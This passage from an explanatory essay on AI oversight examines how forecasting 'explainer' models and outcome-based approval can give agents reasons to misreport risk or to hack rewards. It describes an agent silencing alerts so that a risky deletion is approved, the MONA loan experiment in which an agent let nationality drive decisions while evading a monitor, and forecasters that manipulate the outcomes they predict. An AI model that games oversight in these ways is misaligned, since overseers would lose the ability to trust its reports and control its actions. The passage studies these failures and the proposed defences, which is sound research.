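The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the event is, and the report does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the explainer reports what it believes. For the clean-up, q is 0.3, so an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. A report of 0.19 adds 0.11², or about 0.012, which raises the expected loss to about 0.222.

The logarithmic score is ln p if the loss happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. Its expected value is

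q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

This rises as p increases towards q and falls once p passes q, so an honest report is again best. For the clean-up, an honest report scores −0.611 on average, while a report of 0.19 scores −0.646.

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that stating one's true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) notes that a score can be proper without being strictly proper. Paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper because no other report earns more than an honest one, but it gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

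The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare disasters. If an explainer believes the probability of a disaster is 0.01 but reports 0.001, its expected Brier loss rises by less than 1%, while its expected logarithmic loss rises by about 25%. The logarithmic score is therefore better when the approver cares about small chances of great harm, although an explainer that gives a disaster zero probability receives an infinite loss if it happens.

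A forecaster can score well just by knowing how often an event happens. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), an analysis of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares each model with a forecaster that knows only that rate. For the clean-ups, where 20 in every 100 carry a risk of 0.3 and the rest 0.05, that forecaster would always predict 0.10 and have an expected Brier score of 0.090. A forecaster that knew the true risk of every clean-up would have an expected score of 0.080. Only this second forecaster would keep the 20 dangerous clean-ups from running, but it would take roughly 300 scored clean-ups for the difference between the two scores to reach twice its standard error.

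These arguments for honesty assume that every forecast gets a score and that the forecast does not affect the event. Neither is true when an approver acts on the forecasts.

### Refused proposals have no outcome

When the approver refuses a clean-up, nobody finds out what the clean-up would have done. Training still has to assign a reward for the explainer's forecast, and the two obvious choices both encourage lying.

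Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss for a scored forecast and 0 for an unscored one. If the explainer estimates the risk at 0.3 and reports that estimate, the clean-up is refused and the reward is 0. If it reports 0.19 instead, the clean-up runs and the expected reward is 1 − 0.222, or about 0.78. This gives the explainer an incentive to get dangerous proposals approved, even though approval isn't directly rewarded.

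Now suppose the procedure instead penalizes the explainer by its Brier loss, with no penalty for unscored forecasts. An explainer that believes the risk is 0.3 can report it without penalty, because the clean-up is then refused and the forecast is never scored. If the explainer believes the risk is 0.1, an honest report gets the clean-up approved and carries an expected penalty of 0.09. Reporting 0.25 gets it refused and avoids the penalty, so this explainer exaggerates the risk of safe actions.

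Adding 1 to every score doesn't change which report is best, so deducting losses is equivalent to giving a refused proposal a score of 1. A score between 0 and 1 for refusals might therefore work. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a theorem on which scoring rules keep an expert honest under any given way of turning forecasts into decisions. Applied to the clean-up, the theorem allows a fixed score of 0.84 for each refusal. This equals 1 − 0.2 × 0.8, the score an honest explainer would expect from an approved clean-up with a risk exactly at the limit.

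| Payment for a refused proposal | Believes 0.3, reports 0.3 (refused) | Believes 0.3, reports 0.19 (approved) | Believes 0.1, reports 0.1 (approved) | Believes 0.1, reports 0.25 (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

A reward of 0.84 for refused proposals makes honesty the better choice in both cases. But this works only while the reward matches the approver's limit. If the approver lowered the limit to 0.1 and the reward stayed the same, an explainer that believed 0.15 would get 0.84 for reporting it honestly and about 0.87 for reporting just under 0.1. The exact number reported for a refused proposal is also meaningless, since 0.21 and 0.99 both get 0.84. An approver who wanted to know whether a safer version of the clean-up might be acceptable would learn little from it.

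The problem is harder when the approver chooses among several commands. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can reliably lead a single expert to reveal the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example, in which one action has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome and another has a 0.25 chance. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expert's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the expert claims that the first has only a 0.2 chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score is −0.56. The expert scores higher by lying because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

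Several forecasters trading with one another can have the same problem. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, forecasters trade in a separate prediction market for each possible action. The decision maker acts on the final forecasts and cancels the bets on the actions not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar bets and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also lowers the wind forecast to zero, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns money for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes the worse investment because the trader could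 profit from the correction only if the company chose solar.

### Running some refused proposals at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues address the problem by giving every action some chance of being carried out and dividing each score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never grades. If every question might be selected, and rarely selected questions count for proportionately more, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

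For the clean-up, suppose the approver runs one refused proposal in 20, chosen at random, and the procedure multiplies the loss on it by 20. An honest explainer gets the clean-up refused, and its expected loss is

1/20 × 20 × 0.21 = 0.21

If the explainer reports 0.19, the clean-up always runs, the loss counts once, and the expected loss is 0.222. An honest report now has the lower expected loss by 0.012, the same margin as when every forecast is scored. The explainer no longer gains by changing the decision, because the weights cancel the effect on its expected loss.

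Chen, Kash and colleagues also proved that a decision market can ensure full honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that is never taken, they expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can be honest for at most one of them.

In the running example, this would mean running about one of the 20 dangerous clean-ups in every 100 proposals, with a 0.3 chance of losing needed records. The 80 safer clean-ups would cause four such losses in total, so a company might accept the extra risk to get an honest explainer. It could not accept the same policy for commands that might erase its only backup or shut down a hospital's systems, because the approver would sometimes have to run a command they had rejected as too dangerous.

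Making the experiments rarer has limited benefit. If only one in 1,000 refused clean-ups is run, an honest explainer's loss will be zero in 999 cases and either 90 or 490 in the remaining one. The advantage of 0.012 is very hard to detect when losses vary that much. Hudson notes more generally that arbitrarily small probabilities need arbitrarily large amounts of training data. The approver can't rely on empty threats to run refused actions either. Chen, Kash and colleagues observe that experts only have to believe that the decision maker might take any action, but a threat to take an action everyone knows to be bad may not be credible. In reinforcement learning a threat would do even less, since the explainer's weights change only in response to scores it receives.

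They also consider asking an expert only for a recommendation and paying the expert a share of the resulting profit, which lets the decision maker always follow the advice. Hudson objects that this scheme requires putting a value on every outcome and can fail when an outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report honestly. An explainer paid this way would also have a stake in the result, like the agent in ordinary reinforcement learning.

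Two other approaches seem more practical for the database. The company could run every proposed clean-up, including the refused ones, on a copy of the database connected to copies of the programs that use it. This would show whether a clean-up crashes the billing program, but not whether an accountant will ask in March for an old invoice.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable proxies for the consequences, so that the score no longer depends on which action the decision maker takes. The company could do this by changing the question to "Will anything try to read these records in the next 90 days?" If the approver refuses the clean-up, any reads appear in the access log. If the clean-up runs, failed attempts can appear there instead. The proxy is imperfect because a routine virus scan might read every record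 even if nothing needs them. But it lets the company score every forecast without deleting records the approver wanted to keep. Many actions, such as sending an angry letter to a customer, have no equally convenient proxy.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A useful warning often prevents the event it predicts. Suppose a milder clean-up has a 0.15 risk of permanent loss, and staff make a fresh backup whenever the explainer reports a risk above 0.1. Any report above 0.1 then lowers the true risk to 0.01, and any other report leaves it at 0.15, so no report can be correct. The explainer gets the best Brier score by reporting just above 0.1, which triggers the backup but matches neither risk.

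Researchers call forecasts with this kind of influence performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest forecast as a fixed point, a number the forecaster still believes after announcing it. The paper shows that the best-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point, even when one exists. In its simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

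In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasting 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe and forecasting 0.9 probably ruins it, yet both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. The AI also has a reason to cause a bank run, even though the score is strictly proper, because announcing a run with certainty makes the probability of a run 0.946 and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

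The cause is the term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier loss. It is harmless when q is fixed, but a forecaster that can influence q can lower its expected loss by making the outcome more predictable. For forecasts with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scores whose best reports are arbitrarily close to honest, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

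Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raised the score, including any effect the forecast had on the outcome. A developer could instead treat each recorded outcome as a fixed label and adjust the explainer only towards that label, as in ordinary supervised learning. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind, such as repeatedly refitting the forecaster to the outcomes its last forecasts produced, lead to fixed points or close to them. Training on fixed labels would also remove the direct reward for understating the clean-up's risk to get it approved. It would not supply the missing outcomes, so an explainer that wrongly put a safe clean-up's risk at 0.4 would never be corrected. Hudson warns that manipulation could still appear if the model learned to search for high-scoring forecasts, or if developers or customers kept choosing the forecasters with the best records.

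### Conditions, hidden forecasts and rivals

One response is to ask the explainer for a separate forecast for each possible reaction. In the backup example, it would give 0.01 with a fresh backup and 0.15 without one, and both can be correct whatever the staff decide. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer when the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated condition. The condition therefore has to be detailed. "If the clean-up runs" is too broad if the forecast could affect whether staff make a backup first.

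Even when a correct forecast exists, the explainer may score better by reporting a different one. The outcome is easier to predict with the backup, so the explainer can raise its score by exaggerating the risk of going without it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail here in general. One of their solutions scores the forecaster on an estimate of how far the forecast is from the true probability, which removes the reward for a predictable outcome. For a yes-or-no event, two independent trials would be enough to make this estimate, because the average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)², where p is the forecast, q is the true probability, and y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no). Running both trials might be feasible on copies of a database, but not on a company's real records, which can be deleted only once.

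In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) instead propose sometimes hiding the forecast. Their oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, an erasure occurs, meaning that nobody reads the answer and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Because the oracle can be rewarded only when nobody sees its answer, its best answer is an accurate forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. They call this design a counterfactual oracle.

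One test of the idea used a small network as the oracle, which predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Predictions that people could read were partly self-fulfilling. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the published ones, because it was forecasting what profits would be if nobody read its predictions.

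For warnings, that is often the right forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted harm. It describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the model the oracle uses for planning. An approver would likewise want to know that the clean-up is dangerous if nobody intervenes, even if the warning leads someone to intervene.

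Hiding the forecast also stops the explainer from influencing which of its forecasts get scored, but dangerous actions still have to run. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased. The same applies to the clean-ups. An approver with no forecast would accept all of them, since their average risk is 0.10. If the system hid 5% of forecasts, about one of the 20 dangerous clean-ups in every 100 proposals would run, the same as with random execution at one in 20. The approver couldn't replace a hidden forecast by asking a second explainer, because the first would then be predicting what happens when the approver has read the second one's answer.

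Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If two explainers judge the clean-up and it doesn't run, both get zero. If it runs, the more accurate one gains what the other loses. An explainer can't raise its score by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both equally.

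Suppose the approver acts on the lower of two explainers' forecasts, and both explainers estimate the risk at 0.3. If one reports 0.19 and the other reports 0.3, the approver allows the clean-up and the first explainer's expected loss to the second is 0.11², or about 0.012, so it no longer gains by understating the risk. Now suppose both estimate the risk at 0.1 but report 0.25, which leads the approver to refuse. Either one can then switch to 0.1 and get the clean-up approved, for an expected gain of 0.15², or about 0.023, from the other, so exaggerating the risk is not stable either. Hudson proves that this arrangement leads the decision maker to the best action, and that among scores that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can do so.

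The competition does not guarantee honest forecasts for actions that don't run. Hudson shows that a decision maker who randomises can get honest forecasts for the actions they would be willing to take anyway, without risking a catastrophic one. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and have settled into their best strategies. Early in training, an approver who always acted on the lower forecast would accept any dangerous clean-up whose danger either explainer underestimated. With two explainers, the approver could use the average instead, and Hudson proves a similar result for that rule.

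The experiments used an invented environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and the training deliberately rewarded forecasters for influencing the choice. A model trained without competition became most accurate about the actions the decision maker ended up choosing, because it steered the choice towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing. With competition, both accuracy and benefit kept rising. Competition also removed most of the manipulation from a model that had already learned it. These results are encouraging, but the environment was very small, and Hudson calls for tests on real data.

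### Late outcomes, vague forecasts and missing questions

Some damage takes a long time to appear. If the company waits a year for each outcome, the agent and the explainer may both have changed by the time the score arrives. If it shortens the period, the explainer forecasts only the damage discovered within that period. Suppose the clean-up has a 0.3 risk of destroying needed records, but only half of such losses are discovered within 90 days. The correct 90-day forecast is then 0.15, which is below the approver's limit. The approver would have to either lower the limit or ask a second, long-term question that the company could rarely score.

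Developers can shorten the wait by training on past clean-ups whose results they already know. Forecasting companies do something similar when they give their models snapshots of old data and ask about events that have since happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses, warns that information about the answers often leaks into such tests. If an explainer could see a log entry written after an old clean-up, it could find the result there and appear better at prediction than it is.

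The forecast also has to be specific enough to score. "This may cause problems for some teams" would fit almost any outcome. A usable question specifies the records, what counts as needing them, a date and who will check. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a more flexible method for agents in text-based simulations. The agent predicts in its own words what it will observe after an action, and a judge model compares this with the real observation to decide whether the agent predicted the action's effect correctly. This allows richer descriptions than a single number, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't reward the agent for stating how sure it is, and a lenient judge might accept a vague prediction.

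With any method, training can only score predictions against the outcomes that someone recorded. If the person who checks the database misses half the losses, the explainer scores best by reporting a risk of 0.15 when the true risk is 0.3. It then learns to predict what the checker will record, much as the human simulator in the SmartVault example learned to predict what people would conclude.

An explainer can also answer every question well but leave out the most important consequence because nobody asked about it. If all the questions concern the billing program, even a perfect forecaster has no reason to mention that a court has ordered the company to keep the records. A standard list of questions for every deletion would help with familiar dangers. For unfamiliar ones, developers could add a broad question, such as whether anyone will report serious harm from the command, but the approver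 would not know from the resulting probability what to look into.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a reward that could fill part of this gap by letting the oracle choose which outcome to name as well as its probability. In one version, naming an outcome with probability p scores 2p − p² if the outcome happens and −p² if it doesn't. If the oracle honestly reports its probability q, its expected score is q². An explainer that assigns a probability of 0.3 to a billing failure and 0.1 to a legal penalty therefore has an expected score of 0.09 for naming the first and 0.01 for naming the second, so it will name the billing failure even if nobody asks about billing. However, the most likely harm may not be the worst, so developers would still need to weight the reward by severity or ask for several harms.

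### How well current models predict

On ordinary questions about public events, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One AI company's forecasts take ten minutes and cost a few dollars each, while a forecast from a team of leading human forecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. An agent could reasonably wait ten minutes for a forecast before permanently deleting records, but that is too long to wait before a routine file edit.

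The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, objects that the human results date from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, notes that forecasters receive the current market price on the benchmark's market questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 reliably did better than that price. An explainer judging a company's private database has no market price to start from.

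The explainer's forecasts are also conditional, since they predict what will happen if a particular command runs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year before the article appeared and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the models had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. Success at predicting elections and oil prices is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can predict what a clean-up will do.

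Tests on agents' own actions are closer to the explainer's task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how computer environments respond, then examined the predictions it made while working on command-line tasks. The share of its explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after. In one task involving a mail server, the trained model correctly predicted that changing the routing settings would fail because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks those settings, so it changed the list of recipients instead. The untrained model got the order of the two steps wrong and ran out of time.

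More than a fifth of the trained model's predictions were still wrong. The predictions concerned immediately visible effects, whereas a deleted record may not matter for months. The percentages also exclude turns in which the model made no prediction, so they don't show how often it failed to consider a consequence.

An approver also needs to know what difference the clean-up makes. If clean-ups tend to happen when a database is already failing, a forecaster can correctly predict trouble afterwards even though the clean-up did not cause it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to isolate that decision's effect. A company could likewise run its copied database many times with the clean-up and many times without it.

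## How outcome-trained predictions can bring reward hacking back

Even an accurate forecast can do harm in training if the agent can affect how outcomes are measured. Suppose the company judges past clean-ups by counting alerts from programs that failed to read a record. The agent proposes a command that deletes the records and also silences most of these alerts. The command still has a 0.3 chance of causing a real loss, but only one loss in six would set off an alert. An explainer trained on past results has learned that commands like this lead to few alerts, and it correctly forecasts a 0.05 chance of a recorded loss. This is below the approver's limit of 0.2, so the approver allows the command, and training rewards the agent for silencing the alerts.

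Outcomes affected the agent's training even though nobody showed them to the agent. They trained the explainer, whose forecast changed the approver's decision, and the approval then trained the agent. The explainer was honest and received no reward for the approval, so separating its reward from the agent's does not prevent this.

### From outcomes to the agent's reward

Let y be the measured result of taking action a in situation s, with higher values being better. An explainer that forecasts y perfectly reports its expected value, E[y | s, a]. If the approver simply passes this number on as the approval, training favours the action with the largest

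rᴵ(s, a) + E[y | s, a]

If y is the sum of all later rewards, this is what ordinary RL maximises, including the terms that MONA deleted. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that the best possible agent would collect, MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the original reward. They offer this as evidence that MONA agents can be very capable. But if the original reward has a flaw, the optimal agent may exploit it.

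Real approvers also use their own judgement. Suppose the approver gives a graded score,

rᴬ = (1 − w) · J + w · F

where J is the approver's own opinion of the command, F is the forecast chance that nobody records a loss, and w is the weight on the forecast. For the plain clean-up, J is 0.6 and F is 0.70. Silencing the alerts looks slightly odd, which lowers J to 0.5, but it raises F to 0.95. The agent then gains from silencing them if 0.25w is greater than 0.1(1 − w), which is true once w exceeds about 0.29. In this invented case, the approver doesn't have to defer to the explainer completely for the hack to return.

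MONA relies on that small drop in J. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) that the preparatory steps of a hack often look strange to people. People would therefore tend to score such a step below an ordinary one, even if they didn't know its purpose. A confident forecast of a good result can outweigh that suspicion.

### The loan experiment

The MONA paper tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes, using invented loan applications that listed each applicant's age, income, expenses, occupation, education, gender and nationality. Farquhar and colleagues labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Nationality therefore always matched the label, while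 the applicant's finances matched it 70% of the time. The labels stand in for how the loans would turn out, since the experiment did not simulate repayment.

The agent, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked in two steps. It first read the application and wrote a summary of the relevant factors. A second copy of the model, with fixed weights, monitored the summary and penalised any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. The agent then saw only its own summary and decided whether to accept or reject the application. It earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. An agent that ignored nationality and always went by the applicant's finances would average

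0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

so a higher average would suggest that nationality was influencing the decisions.

Under ordinary RL, the reward for the decision also trained the summary. The agent's score rose well above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality.

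The MONA agent received the same rewards, but only the monitor's judgement trained the summary, and only the decision reward trained the decision. It scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference. The monitor had no information about which summaries would lead to high scores, so its judgement could not pass any on to the agent.

In another version, Farquhar and colleagues kept the short-sighted training but changed the source of approval. A frozen decision-maker read each of the agent's summaries and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hack returned, with the agent learning to write summaries that let nationality influence the frozen model. Once again, changing the nationality changed the decisions.

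The frozen model did not prevent this. Its weights never changed, so it could not learn to cooperate with the agent, but the agent could still learn what swayed it. A further test suggests that learning this was the easier part of the hack. The researchers gave an untrained decision-maker summaries that the ordinary RL agent wrote at different points in its training. Early on, the agent's hack worked nearly as well on that model as on the agent itself. The agent found a better version only later, and that version depended on its own training in how to read the summaries. Freezing an outcome-trained explainer would therefore not be enough to stop an agent from exploiting it.

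The monitor did not cause the agent to conceal nationality either. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality. Removing a penalty may therefore do little to reveal a hack.

This was a small experiment with two steps and deliberately biased labels. It also had no explainer, since the approval came from an actual decision, not a forecast of one. But a forecaster trained on enough summaries and their scores would learn which summaries score well, and an approver who followed its forecasts would reward those summaries.

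### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In general, they expect approval that depends more on achieved outcomes to produce higher measured rewards but less safety.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. The approver imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help | Rules out any plan the approver could not carry out |
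| 2. The approver predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Misses good plans the approver cannot understand |
| 3. The approver delegates either prediction to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that the reason is illegitimate |
| 4. The approver finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result becomes the approval | The agent can nudge the approver into completing a hack unknowingly |
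| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary RL, except that hacks can't use anything the simulator leaves out |
| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary RL |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The frozen decision-maker shows the weakness of the fourth method. Heath later tried several imperfect approvers in the camera gridworld but left approval from simulated outcomes for future work. There is therefore still little evidence about where on this list the protection fails.

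An explainer trained on outcomes belongs with the third method. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market on the loan decisions. Traders notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high score. They are paid for predicting the score correctly, so the price reflects what they noticed, but the approver can't tell from the price what that was. The approver sees a high price, approves the summary and rewards the hack.

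The third method could be less safe than its rank suggests. If the explainer learns from what happened after the agent's past actions, its forecasts approach the average result of actually letting the agent finish the task. An approver who always followed those forecasts would give nearly the same rewards as the sixth method, with less noise.

In the interview, Filan points out that knowing a little more can make an approver worse. The danger arises when the approver can foresee that a plan will lead to a high reward but can't see that the reward comes from cheating. An approver who couldn't foresee the reward would have no reason to favour the plan, and one who saw the cheating would reject it. Lindner agrees, but he finds it hard to think of cases in which a person could predict the future that well and still miss what was wrong with the steps leading to it. He accepts that a prediction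 market could be such a case. Filan's other example is an agent that sets up a company. A person might correctly expect the company to make money, because that is its purpose, without knowing how.

Training on outcomes pushes an explainer towards this middle position, because its score depends on whether the event happens, not on whether its reason is right. It still has an advantage over rewarding the agent for outcomes directly, because people can judge an action before its effects influence their judgement. Filan imagines an agent that makes a mildly intoxicating chemical, which leads its user to rate the agent highly. Lindner answers that a user who saw a simulation of this beforehand would be more sceptical than one who rated the agent after taking the chemical. Likewise, an approver who reads a forecast before the clean-up can ask why so few alerts are expected.

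### The case for showing evaluators the outcome

Other researchers have argued that evaluators should see more of the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an AI's advice can mislead an evaluator who has to guess its consequences. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the result.

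In the main test, a chatbot advised a simulated shopper who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of all three products on offer, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper chose a product or bought nothing, then learned whether the purchase met the requirement. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

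The outcome simulator isn't given the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot can influence what the shopper buys but not what the simulator reports about the product. For example, a false claim about 8K resolution may lead to a sale, but it can't make the television look suitable afterwards.

Training a small model, Llama-2-7b, on ratings given straight after the conversation produced mostly top ratings but an average true utility of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, true utility was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when a copy of the chatbot's own small model ran the simulation, so the method did not need a very accurate simulator.

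Liang and colleagues then tested a newer small model, Llama-3-8B, in a study with 200 people. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and regret is the share of buyers who chose to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
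| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that outcomes can expose misleading advice that an evaluator misses. However, they chose from a few fixed questions and read answers the models had written in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight fixes misleading advice, a single-step problem, but brings back multi-step hacks. They cite the return of the loan hack as an example. For future superhuman models, they think it would be safer to keep approval based on foresight and address single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

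The two experiments are easier to reconcile than the two recommendations. In the shopping experiment, the score measured something the shopper wanted, so advice that raised the score also helped the shopper. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded a use of nationality that the designers had ruled out, and feeding that score back into approval brought the flaw with it. Hindsight therefore seems useful if the outcome measure is sound, but risky otherwise. In the clean-up case, hiding the agent's arguments from the simulator would not be enough, because the simulator still has to run the command that silences the alerts.

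### Possible repairs

A company could ask the explainer to forecast specific consequences rather than an overall score. In the clean-up, the question "Will the command change any alerts?" would have exposed the trick, as would "Will the applicant's nationality affect the decision?" in the loan experiment. Someone still has to think of the question, as with any forecast.

Researchers have tested forecasts like these mainly as checks on agents that have already finished training. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the short-term and long-term effects of each action, list the safety rules the action would break and explain each violation. If every option looked too risky, the system had the agent revise its plan. In their opening example, which is close to the clean-up, deleting logs can make later audits impossible. They report safety scores above 97.6%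 on two benchmarks.

A later test found less consistent benefits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared four agents with and without a predictor that could block their actions. In office-style computer tasks, blocking raised all four agents' scores for following safety rules by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the rate of confirmed safe success rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Predictions of safety problems became much less reliable further ahead. Some of the safety gains persisted after Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so agents may have benefited partly just from having to reconsider their actions.

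Neither study trained the agent on approvals that depended on the forecasts. The closest test is Heath's gridworld, where one classifier estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the camera hack. The difference between the two estimates was used as the approval. In his best run the agent did not hack, which is mildly encouraging, but it also rarely did anything useful. The method also needed examples labelled as hacking, which developers would not have for a hack they had never noticed.

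Another fix is to require the explainer to give the mechanism along with the predicted number. An explainer that wrote "few alerts, because the command silences them" would give the approver a reason to refuse. Filan suggests that imagining the mechanism carefully might protect an approver. But a score based on outcomes doesn't reward the explainer for getting the mechanism right, so the mechanism needs its own training or checks. For the clean-up, the approver could ask for a second forecast with the alerts left on. If the risk of a recorded loss rises from 0.05 to 0.3, most of the apparent safety comes from silencing the alerts.

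The company could also score forecasts on measurements the agent cannot influence, such as a count of failed reads on a server the agent cannot access. In the camera gridworld, putting the camera out of the agent's reach would have kept the agent from blocking it. But protecting the measurement would not have prevented the loan hack, because the researchers had fixed the labels in advance and the agent already had no way to alter them. The agent scored high because the labels rewarded using nationality.

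Farquhar and colleagues also compare their frozen decision-maker to decoupled approval, an earlier proposal for keeping an agent's actions from corrupting the feedback it learns from. The hack returned in that test, which shows that taking the score from another model's behaviour is not enough to prevent it.

| Repair | Exposes the silenced alerts? | Exposes the loan hack? | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
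| Forecast named consequences | If someone asks about alerts | If someone asks about nationality | Mostly as a check on trained agents, and in one gridworld as a training signal |
| Require the mechanism | If the explainer reports it correctly | If the explainer reports it correctly | Explanations accompany some run-time forecasts, but not in approval training |
| Use measurements beyond the agent's influence | Yes | No | Partly, in hindsight simulation |

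A company could also leave the forecast out of the agent's training. The approver would score each proposal before reading the forecast, and only that score would train the agent. The approver would then read the forecast and decide whether to run the command. None of these experiments tested this arrangement. The agent would not learn from the forecast to silence alerts, but it would also learn nothing from it about which clean-ups are dangerous.

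Keeping outcomes out of training has risks too, because an agent can exploit a judge of individual steps. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers trained a video-editing agent on a mixture of the final result and a model's scores for each step. Late in training, the step scores continued to rise while the results got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3% when only the final result was rewarded. The researchers fixed this by gradually reducing the weight on the step scores to zero, which left the final result as the only reward. This is the opposite of MONA's approach, and it makes sense when developers can trust their measure of the result.

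## How the agent and the explainer can come to work together

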